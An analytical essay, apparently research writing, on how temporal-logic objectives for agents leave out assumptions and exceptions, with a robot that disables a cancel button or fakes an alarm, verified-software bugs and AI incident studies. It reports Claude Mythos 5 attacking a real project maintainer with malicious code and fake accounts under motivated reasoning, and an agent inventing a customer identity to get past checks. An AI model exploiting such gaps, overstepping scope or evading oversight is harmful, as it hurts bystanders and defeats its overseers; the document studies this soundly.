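Conner and colleagues found a subtler version of the same problem in 2026. They used slugs to synthesize controllers for a simulated robot that fetches bread and butter from a kitchen and puts them on a dining table. Each attempt to move, grab or place something can fail, so the robot needs an assumption that retrying eventually works. For moving, they first wrote

$$GF(move \rightarrow X\, done)$$

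where "move" is true when the robot tries to move and "done" is true when the move succeeds. But the robot has to log each failure before it tries again. It isn't trying to move during the logging step, so the implication is true at that step. The environment can therefore make every attempt fail and still satisfy the assumption. The specification was unrealizable for all 22 orders in which they declared its variables. (The order can affect which strategy slugs returns.)

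The natural repair is a flag, "pending", that turns on when the robot tries to move and stays on until a move succeeds. The assumption becomes

$$GF(pending \rightarrow X\, done)$$

This made the specification realizable in all 44 trials (the same 22 orders, each with two encodings of the robot's actions). But all 44 strategies contained a trap from which the robot could never finish the task. In the strategy described in detail, the robot keeps repeating its "place item" action and never tries to move again. A move can't succeed unless the robot attempts it, so "pending" stays on and "done" stays off. The robot makes the assumption false by not attempting the move, so the specification no longer requires it to deliver anything.

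Conner and colleagues then added a requirement that the robot keep retrying while a move is pending. The resulting strategy was the same, including the trap, because once the assumption was broken, the robot no longer had to meet this requirement either.

A check adapted from earlier work can warn designers about such assumptions. It replaces the system's goal with an impossible one and removes the system's other requirements. If the system can still win, it can only do so by making the environment violate an assumption. The check warned about the assumption involving the pending flag, but it also warned about the same kind of assumption in a specification for a coffee machine whose controller worked properly. A warning shows that the specification allows a controller to win this way, but someone still has to examine the controller to see whether it does.

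Dropping the assumption and weakening the goal worked. The robot now had to ensure that, infinitely often, either the task was finished or an attempt had just failed. If only finitely many attempts fail, the robot must finish the task. If failures keep recurring, it may never finish, even if some attempts succeed. In this model, the environment alone decides which attempts fail. A robot that could choose attempts bound to fail, such as driving into a locked door, would have another way to satisfy its goal without delivering the butter.

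### What if the agent had to satisfy both A and B?

An agent that maximizes the probability of satisfying A → B has the same incentive as a synthesized controller, because

$$\Pr(A \rightarrow B) = \Pr(\neg A) + \Pr(A \wedge B)$$

Suppose an agent's goal formula includes the assumption that nobody ever presses the cancel button, but the agent can reach the button. The agent would satisfy the formula with probability 0.9 by working honestly and with probability 1 by pressing the button.

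The designer could ask for A ∧ B instead, so that the agent gains nothing by breaking the assumption. But the agent then has a reason to make other people comply with the assumption. If A is "nobody ever presses cancel", the agent does better by disconnecting the button.

Leaving out the assumption can have the same effect, just as the agent that had to preserve an archive had a reason to lock its owners out. The designer wants the agent to do its job if nobody cancels and to leave the button alone, but none of these three formulas requires it to leave the button alone.

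### Exceptions to a prohibition

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine and must never enter an isolation ward:

$$F\,delivered \wedge G\,\neg in\_ward$$

A patient collapses in the ward while the robot is outside with the floor's only defibrillator. Entering the ward would violate the formula, so the robot stays out, even if it predicts that the patient will die.

The designer adds an exception, that the robot may be in the ward while the emergency alarm is on:

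$$G(in\_ward \rightarrow alarm)$$

Suppose the robot has a 0.95 chance of making its delivery if it goes around the ward and a 0.99 chance if it takes the shortcut through it. If there is an alarm button in the corridor, the best policy is to press it and take the shortcut, even though nobody is ill.

So the designer excludes alarms that the robot set off by pressing the button. The robot can still unplug a patient's heart monitor, which sets off the alarm automatically. The new wording is also too strict. If the robot is the first to find a collapsed patient and rightly presses the button, it can no longer go in to help. The designer could instead exclude every alarm that the robot caused without good reason. The labelling function would then need to determine what caused each alarm, which requires the kind of causal laws used for indirect effects, and somebody would have to define what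 counts as a good reason.

The formula leaves out other conditions too. The alarm may be a drill, or a warning to stay out because of a gas leak. It may be broken on the day a patient collapses. It may also stop while the robot is still in the ward, which would immediately violate the formula. A robot that calculates that this is likely may stay out even in a real emergency. Each exception needs its own conditions, as the exceptions to the rule about moving blocks did.

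The exception also merely permits the robot to enter. Its goal is still to deliver medicine, so it has no reason to help anyone. A clause requiring it to go to the ward whenever the alarm sounds would give it one, but the robot could satisfy that clause by disconnecting the alarm, as with the clause about inspections.

Maoz and Ringert (2019), in *Spectra*, wrote an exception of this kind for a Lego forklift. They wanted it to keep delivering cargo, but obstacles could block it infinitely often, so they required only

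$$GF(dropping \vee emergency\_off \vee low\_obstacle)$$

One clause of the forklift's specification requires that the forklift infinitely often be dropping cargo, have its emergency switch pressed, or detect a low obstacle. If the forklift stops in front of a box, it satisfies this clause for as long as the box remains, and the clause doesn't require it to look for a way around. Maoz and Ringert also had to add a rule against lifting cargo while already loaded, after the forklift did this and destroyed its lifting mechanism.

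The classical default, assuming that nothing is abnormal until there is evidence otherwise, is harder to use for unstated exceptions to an order. When a gripper jams, the robot can observe that the block hasn't moved. The robot may also observe the patient on the floor, but it can treat this as evidence against following its order only if someone has told it to or it has some other way of knowing what people want.

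### Too few conditions or too many

The two kinds of condition go wrong in different ways:

| | Too few | Too many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment assumptions | No strategy can guarantee the goal | A strategy exists, but nothing is guaranteed in the cases the assumptions exclude |
| Exceptions to a prohibition | The agent obeys when nobody would want it to | The agent has more ways around the prohibition |

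Designers are much more likely to notice missing assumptions than excessive ones. If assumptions are missing, a synthesis program reports before deployment that the specification is unrealizable. If there are too many, it returns a controller and a valid proof, and the problem appears only when something happens that the assumptions excluded. This pushes designers toward assuming too much. Georgescu and colleagues warn that people may write assumptions mainly to make a specification realizable rather than to describe the environment.

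An agent that maximizes its probability of satisfying a specification may not even report that the specification is unrealizable. It doesn't need a guarantee of success, so it can start work anyway and follow the policy most likely to succeed.

A realizability check doesn't reveal whether a goal has too few or too many exceptions. The ban on entering the ward is realizable with no exceptions or with a dozen, because the robot can always stay out. Counting the exceptions doesn't help either, because one rule can be too loose and too strict at once. The ban on alarms that the robot has pressed was too loose about the heart monitor and too strict about the rescue.

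## Does a better model of the world solve the problem for objectives?

A better action model would not have fixed the hospital robot's rule about the isolation ward. Even if the robot had known which alarms were drills, which patients were about to die and what would happen if it unplugged a heart monitor, it would have used this knowledge to satisfy the formula. So completely solving the ramification and qualification problems for prediction might still leave them unsolved for objectives.

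Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, group incomplete objectives with the frame and qualification problems. In each case, someone has to fill in what a description leaves out, systematically and in line with common sense. Solutions to the older problems often worked by minimizing something, such as the number of changes. Klassen and McIlraith see avoiding side effects as part of "an objective interpretation problem", which sometimes calls for minimization too.

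One definition of a side effect is any change a plan makes that the goal did not explicitly ask for. If the action model has a fluent for everything that could change, a program can list a plan's side effects before the agent acts by comparing the predicted final state with the initial one. Better prediction therefore helps find side effects, but someone still has to decide which ones to avoid.

In one of their examples, a robot truck has to reach a factory on a grid that it shares with a beaver and a raccoon. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter an oily cell. If it takes the direct route, the beaver can no longer reach a tree or a pile of wood, and the raccoon can no longer reach a fountain. The truck's model predicts all of this correctly, but its goal is only to be at the factory, so the direct route still meets the goal.

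Suppose the truck can clean up to three cells, but keeping the tree, the wood and the fountain all within reach would require cleaning four. It can keep the tree and the wood within reach, or the tree and the fountain. Klassen and McIlraith suggest preserving as many of the other agents' possible goals as the truck can, but this ranks the two options equally, although the first leaves the raccoon with nothing. A more accurate model of the oil would not break the tie. They remark that whether a side effect counts as negative often depends on whom it affects.

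### What carries over from prediction

A causal law describes what will happen but not whether it matters. The law that a nightly wipe destroys everything on the scratch volume is equally useful to an agent protecting the archive and to one trying to get rid of it. If the objective is only that F be low, learning the law doesn't change what the agent does.

Defaults are also claims about the world when they appear in a model, but preferences when they appear in an objective. Researchers could reject versions of "things stay as they are unless something changes them" that predicted flying newspapers, because those predictions were false. But if "change as little as possible" leads the truck to cut off the raccoon, no fact about trucks or raccoons contradicts it, so anyone who wants to reject it has to appeal to what the raccoon needs.

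Observation doesn't reveal the clause missing from the objective either, because a loss that the agent predicted doesn't surprise it. Even a robot that expands its model after every surprise would find nothing to add. Evidence of the missing clause has to come from somewhere else, such as a complaint from the team whose measurements were on the overwritten tape. The agent would then need a reason to treat the complaint as information about its task rather than as another event to predict.

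A better model can even make an incomplete objective more dangerous. A hospital robot can plan to get into the ward by unplugging a heart monitor only if it knows that this sets off the alarm. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that planning systems with learned models may lead people to write incomplete goals more often, because people won't consider all the ways a plan can change the environment. But they also say that a detailed model may let a planner recognize side effects its users never thought of.

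### Why rare exploits don't stay rare

An agent that uses circumscription assumes there is no potato in the tailpipe until it has evidence of one. This is usually reasonable, because potatoes in tailpipes are rare and nobody is searching for a car that has one. A designer can't safely make the same kind of assumption about the objective, that the agent's plan won't exploit a gap in the formula. Even if few plans exploit a gap, the agent chooses among plans and may select one that does.

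Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a gap. If the agent examines N independent candidates, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.999^N$$

| Candidates examined | Probability that at least one exploits the gap |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 |

An agent that finds such a plan won't necessarily choose it, but it will if the plan scores higher than the honest ones, as a cleanup that skips the backup does.

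The figure of 0.99995 is only an illustration, because real planners don't examine independent candidates. If the candidates are small variations on one plan, all 10,000 may miss the gap. But a search that moves toward higher scores may find an exploit after examining far fewer candidates.

Closing gaps makes exploits rarer, but a larger search can cancel this out. If the designer adds clauses until only one plan in a million exploits a gap, the probability that a search of 10,000 candidates includes an exploit is about 0.01. With 10 million candidates, it rises to 0.99995.

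Search also exposes errors in the action model, because a planner tends to pick plans whose chances of success the model overestimates. Those plans often fail when the agent tries them, and the agent can then correct the model. A plan that exploits an error in the objective succeeds by that objective, so there is no failure to prompt a correction.

### How well AI systems predict indirect effects

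The classical theories needed a person to write the causal laws. A language model has learned much common knowledge from text, so it may be able to predict indirect effects without those laws. Language models did badly in early tests. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin et al., 2024) took eight standard planning domains and added fluents that actions change only indirectly. For example, a block is "stable" if it is on the table and clear, and it is clear if no other block is on top of it, so moving one block can make another stable. Some of these chains are four levels deep. The questions gave an initial state and up to 19 actions, and the model had to say what was true afterward.

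When the models had to write out the answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o got none of these questions right and its o1-preview got 18.4%, or 7 of 38, which is a small sample. GPT-4o often left out the indirect effects, even though the prompt described them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it had memorized the original versions of the domains, which don't include these fluents. The models did much better on true-or-false questions, where o1-preview scored between 71% and 86%, depending on the number of actions. A single omission can make a written answer wrong, so a model with a low score may still have gotten parts of its answers right.

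In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) improved on such results by having a language model work through one action at a time, checking whether each action is possible and then writing out the new state. On one set of questions about moving crates, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the whole state from 74% to 95%. Wu and Liu also found wrong answers in the answer key of *ActionReasoningBench* and corrected those they could identify.

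Wu and Liu sort the remaining errors by the three classical problems. Sometimes a model changes an object that the action didn't touch, which they relate to the frame problem. Sometimes it moves a block to the table but fails to mark the block underneath as clear, which is a ramification of the move. It may also fail to recognize that an action's preconditions hold, or add extra ones, which they relate to the qualification problem. This last comparison is loose, because the prompts listed every precondition and the models failed to use the list, whereas McCarthy's problem was that no complete list exists. Wu and Liu describe the domains as "toy" ones.

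These tests used models from 2024, and prediction has improved enormously since then. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which a player has to discover how each game works by playing it. According to *Tycho* (2026), the highest verified score by a model released up to June 2026 was 1.52%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.95%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Part of the improvement may come from new software for running the models that preserves their reasoning between requests. Some researchers also let models keep notes on the state of the world. One setup in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), for example, has a model record in files the states it has visited and the dead ends it has reached.

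A score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't separately measure how well a player predicts indirect effects, but a player could hardly finish these games without learning what its actions lead to. So it seems unwise to base any argument about objectives on the claim that AI systems can't predict ramifications. The games are less informative about incomplete objectives, because each has a definite winning condition, and a player that has misunderstood the goal finds out when it doesn't win.

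### What success at LTL goals implies about prediction

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must have learned to predict its environment if it can satisfy a wide enough range of LTL goals. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always observes the whole state.
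- Each subgoal is a set of states and actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. An optimal agent has δ = 0.

Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. Richens and colleagues describe a procedure that looks only at which actions the agent chooses for which goals, and computes an estimate P̂ that satisfies

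$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The procedure offers the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often turning a key starts a car. We give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways: the key works at most k times in a series of attempts, or it works more than k times. The agent must commit to one with its first action. A competent agent commits to the likelier one, so we can estimate how often the key works from the value of k at which the agent's choice changes.

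If the key works half the time and the agent is optimal for goals with up to 51 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. Reducing the maximum error to 0.01 takes 5,001 subgoals. Even an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate gives an estimate within 0.1 if it can handle goals with up to 101 subgoals.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. For an event with probability 1 in 10,000, an optimal agent with 51 subgoals may be off by 0.002, which is 20 times the true probability. The agent could therefore be unaware that the event can happen. Many qualifications arise from events like this, such as someone putting a potato in a tailpipe. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, so it doesn't cover a driver who can't see the tailpipe.

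The result also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at reaching desired states in the next step even if nothing about the environment's transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about its competence. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and it improved as the agent learned to handle longer sequences of subgoals.

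The theorem means that designers who use LTL can't get a generally capable agent without also getting a good predictor. They might extract the agent's model and use it to check what a plan would do. But the theorem assumes an agent that can pursue goals referring to any state of the environment. An agent trained only to satisfy F low doesn't need that ability, and its policy may contain no information about what happens to the archive. If all of an agent's goals are built from a few labels, the proof doesn't show that it must model differences those labels leave out.

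Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't single out an objective. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can serve "any" well-defined objective. In their account, planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a model and a policy, and their own procedure derives a model from a policy and a goal. The model alone determines neither the goal nor the policy. However good an agent's model becomes, the missing clause has to come from another source, such as the designer's behavior. Even then, one policy in one environment is generally not enough to identify the goal fully.

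Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem proves only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent may therefore have information about a harm without using that information to choose its actions.

### Predicting harm without avoiding it

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 on retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had left internet access on and that the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it attacked a real software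 project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation to find out what the model understood. They went back to just before it submitted the code and edited the summary of earlier work that it would continue from. The edits stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. They also asked it separately about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

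With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect than these facts. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, including Mythos 5.

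The replay doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was considering the harm while it attacked. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack. In the others, the model may never have made the prediction it could make when asked. When Mythos 5 did consider the harm, it often concluded, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file.

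The clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favors completing tasks, though they describe their evidence for that as indirect.

Mythos 5 was following instructions in English, not optimizing a formula, and attacking a bystander was a failure by its developer's standards. An agent that maximizes the probability of satisfying an LTL formula and ignores an unlabelled harm is doing what its designer built it to do. It also has no need for motivated reasoning, because admitting that the harm is real doesn't lower its score. We can therefore learn little about such an agent from Mythos 5's attack rates and bad excuses.

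The lesson that transfers is that a system can predict a harm, and say so when asked, without this changing what it does. For an agent that maximizes the probability of a formula, this already follows because the formula depends only on the trace. The replay shows that the same can happen in an AI system whose objective nobody wrote in logic. The effect of the prohibition also fits the distinction between predictions and objectives, since one instruction changed far more than 16 facts did. But a language model may still disregard an instruction, as Mythos 5 did in those three samples.

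### Could the agent work out what the designer meant?

People are part of the world, so a good enough model of the world includes the designer. Such a model would predict how she would respond to a plan to overwrite another team's tape. Improving the model would therefore eventually give the agent the missing clause. The builder who puts a top on a birdcage without being told to relies on this kind of knowledge.

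Recent AI systems can do this to some extent. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a target that the instructions described as in scope. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Most of the newer models, when they held back, reasoned mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Claude Opus 5 called one such attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do".

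Some of this improvement may not be real, because the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from better alignment. In the same exercises, Mythos 5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account.

Still, the objection seems right about knowledge. An AI system may well be able to work out what a designer would object to, often better than she could have listed it in advance. But an agent that maximizes the probability of φ has no use for that knowledge. It would need a different objective, such as

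$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid \varphi)\ E_{\pi}[U_{\theta}]$$

Here θ is a hypothesis about what the designer wants, U_θ is how good a run is according to that hypothesis, and E_π is the average over the runs that policy π produces. Pr(θ | φ) is the probability of the hypothesis given that the designer wrote φ. The formula φ is now evidence about the goal instead of the goal itself.

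This could make a large difference in the disk task. Deleting the archive succeeds with probability 0.99, and copying it to a fresh tape first succeeds with probability 0.96. Suppose a successful cleanup is worth 1 and losing the archive is worth −10 if the designer cares about it. Then deletion is better only if the probability that she cares is below 0.003, so even a small chance that she wants to keep the archive is enough reason for the agent to copy it first.

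The new objective requires three things that the formula didn't provide. U_θ has to depend on the state of the world, not just the labels, or the agent still can't count the loss of the other team's tape. A designer may leave something out because it is too obvious to mention or because she doesn't care about it, so Pr(θ | φ) requires a model of how people give instructions. Someone also has to decide whose wishes count. If the designer doesn't mind destroying the other team's measurements, an agent that understands her perfectly will destroy them.

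The agent must also interpret the instructions without favoring the plan it already has. Mythos 5 was interpreting its instructions when it concluded that the exercise's designers had planted the maintainer as a target. As it got further into the task, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. An agent that searches for a reading of its task that permits its best plan may find one, just as a search over plans may find an exploit.

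Letting the agent interpret the formula also weakens one of the main reasons for using logic. A synthesized controller comes with a proof that it satisfies the formula as written. If the agent may depart from the formula when it thinks the designer meant something else, the proof no longer covers everything it does. A compromise is to let the agent add restrictions the designer probably wanted but never override a clause she wrote. This would keep the written prohibitions and could protect the other team's tape. It would not supply missing exceptions, because the robot outside the isolation ward would have to override a prohibition to bring the defibrillator to the patient.

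## What failures have omitted effects and assumptions caused in practice?

The hospital robot that stays outside the ward is imaginary, but real machines have followed a written condition when nobody wanted them to, and proofs have relied on assumptions that turned out to be false. In some of these cases, engineers had written the conditions as exact logic. In others, people gave a language model instructions in English, so those cases are only analogous to tasks written in temporal logic.

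### The landing in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the aircraft's computers prevented two of its braking systems from operating for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway.

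These systems were the ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift, and the thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forward. Either could be disastrous if it deployed in flight, so the computers allowed them only under conditions meant to show that the aircraft was on the ground. In the notation of LTL, the conditions were roughly:

$$G\big(spoilers \rightarrow (pressed_L \wedge pressed_R) \vee (spinning_L \wedge spinning_R)\big)$$

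$$G\big(reversers \rightarrow (pressed_L \wedge pressed_R)\big)$$

Here pressed_L means that the shock absorber of the left main landing gear is compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg. spinning_L means that the left wheels are turning at more than 72 knots. pressed_R and spinning_R are defined the same way for the right side.

Other crews had reported sudden wind changes near the runway, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual recommended. The tailwind was also well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. The pilots banked right against a crosswind, and the right landing gear touched down first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. At that speed, the wings still carried too much of the aircraft's weight for the left shock absorber to compress. It compressed nine seconds later, 1,525 m along the runway. The tyres were probably also sliding on water from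 the start of the roll, and the wheel brakes, which need the wheels turning, took about another four seconds to work.

The crew selected full reverse thrust five seconds before the left shock absorber compressed, and the aircraft rolled about 410 m in that time. The commission estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 m beyond the end of the runway to stop. Without the lock, it might therefore have stopped on the runway, although it was already losing some speed during those five seconds. The official cause is the crew's decisions, because they didn't react to the tailwind and landed fast and far along the runway when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The report lists the design of the braking logic as a limit on what they could do.

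The braking logic is a real logical specification, though nothing on board was optimizing it and the computers didn't mispredict anything. The designers wanted to forbid spoilers and reversers in flight, but the labels depended on the shock absorbers and wheels, and in Warsaw those labels were false while the aircraft was on the ground. The logic also had no exception for this case, because the crew couldn't override the lock. The commission recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override. That would have helped in Warsaw, but it would also let a crew deploy the spoilers in the air by mistake, the same drawback as the exception for the hospital alarm.

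Writing such rules formally can expose some of their gaps. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the crew manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation, which helped him find ambiguities and omissions. But a formal description would reveal the problem in Warsaw only if it also covered how a fast landing in a crosswind loads the landing gear.

### Bugs in software with a proof

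Verified software is another case where the specification really is logic. Its developers write a machine-checked proof that the program does what the specification says. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three such research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which runs a service on several servers at once. They read the code and tested it, for example by duplicating network messages and making calls to the operating system fail. They found 16 bugs:

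| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that it would receive each request in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't require the servers to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the program that checks proofs crashed, another tool reported that the proof had succeeded |

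Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for bugs in the protocols that coordinate the servers, but found none there. Protocols are hard to get right, and one year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Those systems were much larger and had many more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked for the part they covered.

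Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the environment. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or repeat them. If the network repeated an old update, a case the proof didn't cover, a server would apply it again and could overwrite newer data. Verdi had a similar problem with its disk. It removed the old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

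One of these bugs did appear in code generated from a verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function preparing the missing entries ran out of memory and crashed another server. The proof didn't account for memory, so having enough of it was an unstated precondition.

The specification bugs are the closest match to an incomplete objective. IronFleet's servers discarded repeated requests, but the specification didn't require this. When Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification, even though a repeated request to add $10 to an account could now add $20. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, since their definition of the guarantee didn't include discarding repeated requests. The servers did so because the programmers had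 chosen to add the feature. A program that searched for the shortest code satisfying the specification could have left it out.

Language models can now write specifications too, and they may leave out clauses. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, discusses a benchmark in which models translate English descriptions into a formal planning language. Up to 96.1% of the translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% of GPT-4o's had the right meaning, and a model trained for the purpose reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models probably do better. But a checker given a valid formula with the wrong meaning will check the wrong thing, and its output won't reveal the mistake.

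### Blocking an agent's actions one at a time

Developers can put a checker between a language-model agent and its tools to block any action that breaks a rule. Dantas and colleagues highlight a study in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They call this result the "verifier tax". Their explanation, which goes well beyond what the original study supports, is that the agents found other unsafe routes. An agent that did this would be like the one that was forbidden to delete an archive and moved it to a disk that the system wiped overnight.

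Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used 165 simulated customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench, 50 for an airline and 115 for a shop. Each came with a written policy, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with no checker, with a checker that had only general guidance, and with one that also had the policy's rules. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. After 2,970 runs, an audit program labelled each run as safe or unsafe. These are the results without a checker and with the policy checker:

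| Model and domain | Completed, no checker | Completed, policy checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed safely, policy checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The share of tasks completed safely (SSR) was already between 0% and 2.6% without a checker, and adding one didn't lower it in any row, so the blocking can't explain why so few runs were safe. Dantas and colleagues claim in their table of evidence that "Enforcement reduces SSR", but these figures don't show a reduction. They do rate the evidence for this claim as "Very Low", the lowest of their four grades, because it comes from one unreplicated study of one kind of simulated task. Seven of the survey's nine main claims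 have the same grade.

The most common violation was using made-up identifiers, which the audit found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up an account for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. This run had no checker, so the agent wasn't looking for a way around a block.

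A checker might not have helped anyway. The instructions that Sah and colleagues published tell it to approve every search for a customer, since that is how an agent establishes who the customer is, and to reject changes to records until the agent has done so. As a formula, the rule is roughly

$$\neg change\ U\ identified$$

An agent can satisfy this rule by looking up a customer it has invented, because the rule fixes the order of the two steps but not where the name comes from. The 94% figure also comes from GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop, nearly all of which contained a made-up identifier. The checker can't have been stopping most of those, so the checker and the audit probably counted different things.

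The low rates may have other causes. The models failed at least 70% of the tasks even without a checker, which limits how many they could complete safely. The audit may also be too strict. Sah and colleagues print a successful run of GPT-OSS-20B with the policy checker on an airline task as an example of a safe recovery, yet their table gives that combination a safe completion rate of 0.0%. Either they didn't count this run or the audit marked it as unsafe.

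In nearly 85% of interventions, agents using these two models failed to find a safe alternative to the blocked action. They went around in circles or stalled rather than finding another unsafe route. Blocking an action removes one option, but the agent still needs an acceptable plan. A more capable agent would be more likely to find one, but it would also be more likely to find any unsafe route that the rules had missed. We can't tell from the study which effect would be larger.

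Blocking an action can also help an agent finish its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), fixed checks before each action improved both safety and task success on a benchmark that scores the final state of the records. The checks stopped the agent from corrupting records in ways it couldn't have repaired later.

### What the rules can detect

Sah and colleagues propose requiring every identifier to appear in the results of an earlier search. This would add a label for where information came from, but the first search would still need a name from another source. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded runs against rules in temporal logic. It similarly concludes that rules about an agent's history depend on reliable information about where data came from, and on benchmarks that record enough to check those rules.

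Broad rules can fail in the opposite way, by flagging harmless behavior. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that the generic rules in its replay study raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. An agent that had to stop at each alarm would needlessly fail at many tasks. So banning a wide category of actions may not solve the problem for a designer who can't list every unsafe one.

Temporal logic can catch violations that are missed by checks of only an agent's logs and the final result. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs a script called audit.py while editing a document. Unknown to the agent, the script creates a forbidden directory, and a later cleanup step removes it. The logs record only that the script ran, and the final state looks clean. The formula G ¬forbidden_directory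 catches the violation because it is false from the moment the directory appears.

Fu and colleagues use the formula to evaluate the agent, not as the agent's goal. The labels still have the same limits, because the researchers reduce overhead by recording only the parts of the environment that their propositions refer to.

### An exercise connected to the internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target in a fictional scenario. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The instructions were in English, so this is an analogy to a logical task, in which the statement about internet access would be a false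 environment assumption.

The instructions also didn't say which systems were in scope. Such a limit would have mattered much less if the models had been cut off from the internet, as assumed, because they couldn't have reached outside organizations. When that assumption failed, the instructions contained no explicit prohibition to replace it. The arbiter's designer similarly relied on the assumption that its channel was never locked.

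In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the false assumption. It described three of the cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it instead attributed the attacks to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. It also said that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

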